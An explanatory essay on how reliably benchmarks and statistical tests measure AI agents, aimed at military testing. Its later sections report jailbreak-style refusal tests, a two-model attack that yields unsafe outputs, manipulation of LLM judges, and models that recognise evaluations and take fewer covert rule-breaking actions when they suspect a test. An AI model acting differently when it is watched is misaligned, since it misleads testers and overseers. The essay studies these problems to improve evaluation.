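In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

The higher score is relevant to someone who will use the model with the adapted set-up on similar problems. The lower one is more useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. An army that puts the model into its own harness can't rely on either score, because its harness may suit the model better or worse than both set-ups. It has to test the model in the harness it will use.

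In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how much the harness matters across 22 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Their main data set contains 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 harnesses at tasks from nine benchmarks. They calculated the reliability of each ranking on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means new tasks or harnesses of the same kind would not change the models' relative standing.

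Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular harness, had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994. Rankings of the models alone had reliabilities of only 0.148 to 0.841, because some models do better in one harness and others in another. More tasks hardly help with this. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking is

V ÷ (V + W ÷ n),

where V is the variance due to lasting differences between models, W is the variance due to how well particular models suit particular harnesses, and n is the number of harnesses. If V and W are equal, the reliability can't exceed 0.50 with one harness, 0.67 with two, or 0.80 with four. In the real data, unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

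This is encouraging for mission testing, since an army fields a complete system. However, a reliable ranking only shows which system is better, and a commander also needs to know how often that system succeeds. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. They also point out that performance on new tasks of the same kind does not show that a benchmark represents real use. Showing that a benchmark does so requires an operational profile.

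### Bayesian tests of model behaviour

Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, applied the beta-binomial update to individual prompts. They assumed that each prompt had its own unknown probability of producing a certain behaviour, sent the prompt to the model many times, and updated a separate beta distribution for each prompt.

In one case study, researchers sent 100 harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and told it to begin each answer with "Sure". When they made the model always choose the most probable next piece of text, which removes randomness, it refused 98 of the requests. They then allowed random choices, as most real services do, and collected 50 answers to each request. The most likely number of requests with a refusal probability above 95 per cent was 94. There was at least one other request that the model almost never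 refused. A test with one fixed answer per request could not have shown which requests the model refuses only some of the time.

The prior was Beta(0.5, 0.5), which favours probabilities near 0 and 1. With this prior, ten refusals in ten attempts give a probability of 0.69 that the model refuses the request more than 95 per cent of the time. Fifty refusals in fifty attempts raise it to 0.98. Ten attempts per request are therefore too few for a confident claim about rare failures, even if the model refuses every time.

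The other case study compared GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano on 80 everyday requests, with a third model judging which answer was better. The judge preferred GPT-4o mini's answers about half the time on average, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 51 to 53 per cent. The results varied widely between requests, and for about 23 of the 80, the judge preferred GPT-4o mini's answer at least three times out of four.

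Longjohn and colleagues also tried choosing each request by how much they expected it to reduce the uncertainty, much as Dynamo chooses tests. In the comparison of the two models, this method gave a stable estimate after an average of about 35 answers per request, while taking the requests in turn had not given one after 50. The method had no clear advantage in the refusal study, where results were similar for most requests.

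Their calculation applies only to the requests in the test set and treats them as independent. They suggest a hierarchical model to allow for dependence between requests, since a language model that answers one request for hacking instructions will probably answer similar ones.

### Why repeated prompts are not independent trials

An agent that solves a task once will probably solve it again. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, running each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80 per cent of the problems.

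Treating the 99 × 5 = 495 runs as independent trials makes the score look too precise. If ρ is the correlation between runs on the same problem, R runs on each of N problems are worth about

NR ÷ [1 + (R − 1)ρ]

independent trials. The median correlation was 0.744, so the 495 runs are worth about 125 trials. One run per problem is worth 99 trials, and even unlimited repeats are worth only 99 ÷ 0.744 = 133. New problems would have been far more informative.

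The right interval depends on whether it describes performance on new problems or on the same ones. Zhou and colleagues found that the usual calculation gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the same 99 problems. The intervals for the same problems were too wide because the calculation treats lasting differences in difficulty between problems as random variation between runs. With corrected intervals for new problems, the researchers could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking. They used a low-randomness setting, and repeated runs would be more useful with a more random one.

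Related questions cause the same problem. Suppose the drone agent's testers write ten questions about each of 20 recorded nights, and results for questions about the same night have a correlation of 0.3. The 200 questions then give about as much information as 200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 54 independent ones.

The steps in an agent's run also depend on one another, because each supplies the input for the next. If each of 50 steps independently has a 99 per cent chance of going right, and any mistake ruins the task, the agent succeeds 61 per cent of the time. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, or make further mistakes because of them, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Testers avoid having to model this dependence by counting the whole run as one trial.

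Dependence between runs is harder to avoid if the agent keeps its memory. Testers could erase the memory before each run to make the trials more independent, but they would then be testing an agent with no notes, while the army will use an agent with months of notes. A better design would start each run from a copy of a realistic memory and use several different memories across the runs.

### Hierarchical models for benchmark scores

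The UK AI Security Institute built HiBayES, a software package for analysing nested test results, where repeated runs are grouped by question, questions by topic, and topics by broader field. Its hierarchical models cover all these levels at once and can handle agent tests with fewer than 20 results (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025, *HiBayES*).

Their example is a safety threshold of 25 per cent correct answers. A model that scores 24.9 per cent would count as safe and one that scores 25.1 per cent as dangerous, although the data can hardly distinguish them. They argue that such decisions should rest on probabilities instead.

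A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with three simpler methods. Methods that ignored how results were grouped gave biased estimates and could suggest false differences between models. Another method, the cluster bootstrap, accounts for the grouping by repeatedly drawing whole groups of results at random and recalculating the score. But on an agent benchmark, its estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times as sensitive to the amount of data as the hierarchical model's.

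Even a hierarchical model can be too confident if it allows too little variation between runs. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek note that repeated tests often vary more than the simple binomial formula predicts, especially for agents. Adding a parameter for this extra variation made their model fit the results of a mathematics test and an agent test much better.

Agents with the same average success rate can also differ in how dependable they are. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80 per cent of runs. The first has an 80 per cent chance of success on every task, while the second always succeeds on four tasks out of five and always fails on the fifth. On a randomly chosen task, the first has a 33 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row and the second an 80 per cent chance. Users could learn which tasks not to give the second agent, but the first could fail on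 any task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between tasks from variation between runs of the same task by sorting results into scenarios, tasks and repeated runs.

Classical methods can also account for this structure. Zhou and colleagues resampled whole problems, and the coding benchmark *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gives separate classical measures of uncertainty for the choice of tasks and for variation between runs. The developers of the evalstats toolkit also chose classical methods, although they acknowledge in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) that one of their recommendations is evidence in favour of Bayesian ones. The main advantage of the Bayesian approach for a changing agent is that it can carry results forward from earlier versions at a reduced weight.

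### Agents in military command

In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues asked whether existing test methods could support that promise. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 mostly American, British and NATO documents and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found eight assumptions behind these practices and sorted the assumptions into four clusters.

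| Cluster | What ordinary testing assumes | How an agent can violate it | What testers may still be able to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can describe the system's behaviour, inputs and connections beforehand | It chooses its own sources and actions as it works | It stays within a narrow, declared role, and software blocks forbidden actions |
| Stability | Repeated trials are comparable, old results stay valid and the objective stays fixed | Its memory grows and its priorities shift | Its variation between runs stays within a stated range |
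| Composability | Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Agents send each other free text that nobody specified | The assembled system passes its own tests, which testers repeat when its membership changes |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can stop it in time | It produces recommendations faster than people can check them | Richard and colleagues did not assess this |

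In one of their examples, an agent reassigns military units. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas, and it also proposes moving the unit that protects the main force, an hour before that force advances. A tester who groups inputs and outputs by type would put both proposals under "reassign a unit" and might test only the harmless one. Combinatorial coverage would have the same weakness unless the testers had recorded what each unit was protecting.

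An agent can also reach the right final answer by dangerous steps, so Richard and colleagues recommend judging the whole sequence. Testers often use another language model as the judge, because people can't read thousands of long records. But in one study that Richard and colleagues cite, researchers raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent by changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same. Testers need to check the judge against human decisions before they count its verdicts as successes and failures.

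To detect gradual change, they suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent as certified, including its memory, and giving it a sample of the fielded agent's inputs. Growing differences between the two would show that the old results no longer apply, but would not show which agent is right. For groups of agents, they cite an experiment with two models that each complied with harmful requests less than 3 per cent of the time. An attacker who used them together got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time.

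Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can support narrow claims if the methods mature, but not broad claims about the behaviour of the whole system. They acknowledge that they inferred the difficulties mainly from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, and that no operational tests have demonstrated them. They also used only public documents, so classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. Their analysis is a good list of possible problems, but it can't show how often they occur.

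### Matching the test agent to the fielded one

The statistical half of the approach works for agents with few changes, because it needs only outcomes and an accurate description of how they depend on each other. Morphisms are harder to use because nobody can check every text an agent could receive, just as nobody can check every image a detector could receive.

Parts of the harness are an exception. Suppose the drone's agent may send warnings freely but needs the operator's approval before it redirects the drone. Ordinary software can enforce this rule by tracking a few states, such as "waiting" and "approved", and checking each action before it happens. Engineers can prove that this checker never lets an unapproved redirection through. If every action in the fielded system has to pass through the same checker, the guarantee holds whichever model is inside and whatever its memory contains,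 though it does not cover whether the warnings are correct.

For everything else, morphisms serve mainly as a checklist. Before applying a test result to the fielded agent, testers should confirm that the tested and fielded agents have the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions, time limits and harness, and comparable memories. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores show that one mismatch can change a score by 30 percentage points. Hardy and colleagues measure how much changing the harness alters a ranking, which is a first step toward the scale of similarity that Wach and colleagues lacked. But their measurement covers many systems and doesn't predict how a particular change will affect a particular agent.

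### Models that can recognize a test

An agent that can tell a test from real use can match every item on the checklist and still behave differently in use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and conversation records, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Both models and people found tests easier to recognize when the records showed agents at work.

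There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

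The experimental frame is supposed to observe the system without altering it, apart from supplying the chosen inputs. Here the frame supplies an extra input, the signs that a test is under way. Suppose the drone's agent follows its rules 99 per cent of the time when it classifies a situation as a test and 90 per cent of the time otherwise. It correctly identifies 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 10 per cent of real situations for tests. Its success rates are then

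in tests: 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 97.2 per cent
in real use: 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 90.9 per cent.

After 1,000 tests, the testers would put the rate between about 96 and 98 per cent. After 100,000, they would narrow that to between 97.1 and 97.3 per cent but still be wrong by about 6 percentage points. A discount weight would widen the interval without correcting its centre. The error could also be in the opposite direction if an agent treats an obvious test as a game and breaks rules it would follow in real use.

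The error is the difference in recognition (0.8 − 0.1) multiplied by the difference in behaviour (0.99 − 0.90). Testers can reduce the difference in recognition by building tests from real records, with real file names, ordinary mistakes and uneventful stretches. They can estimate the difference in behaviour by adding or removing signs of a test and comparing the results, but this measures only the effect of the signs they think of. Observing the agent in real use avoids the problem if the agent can't tell when someone is watching, but by then the army is already relying on it.
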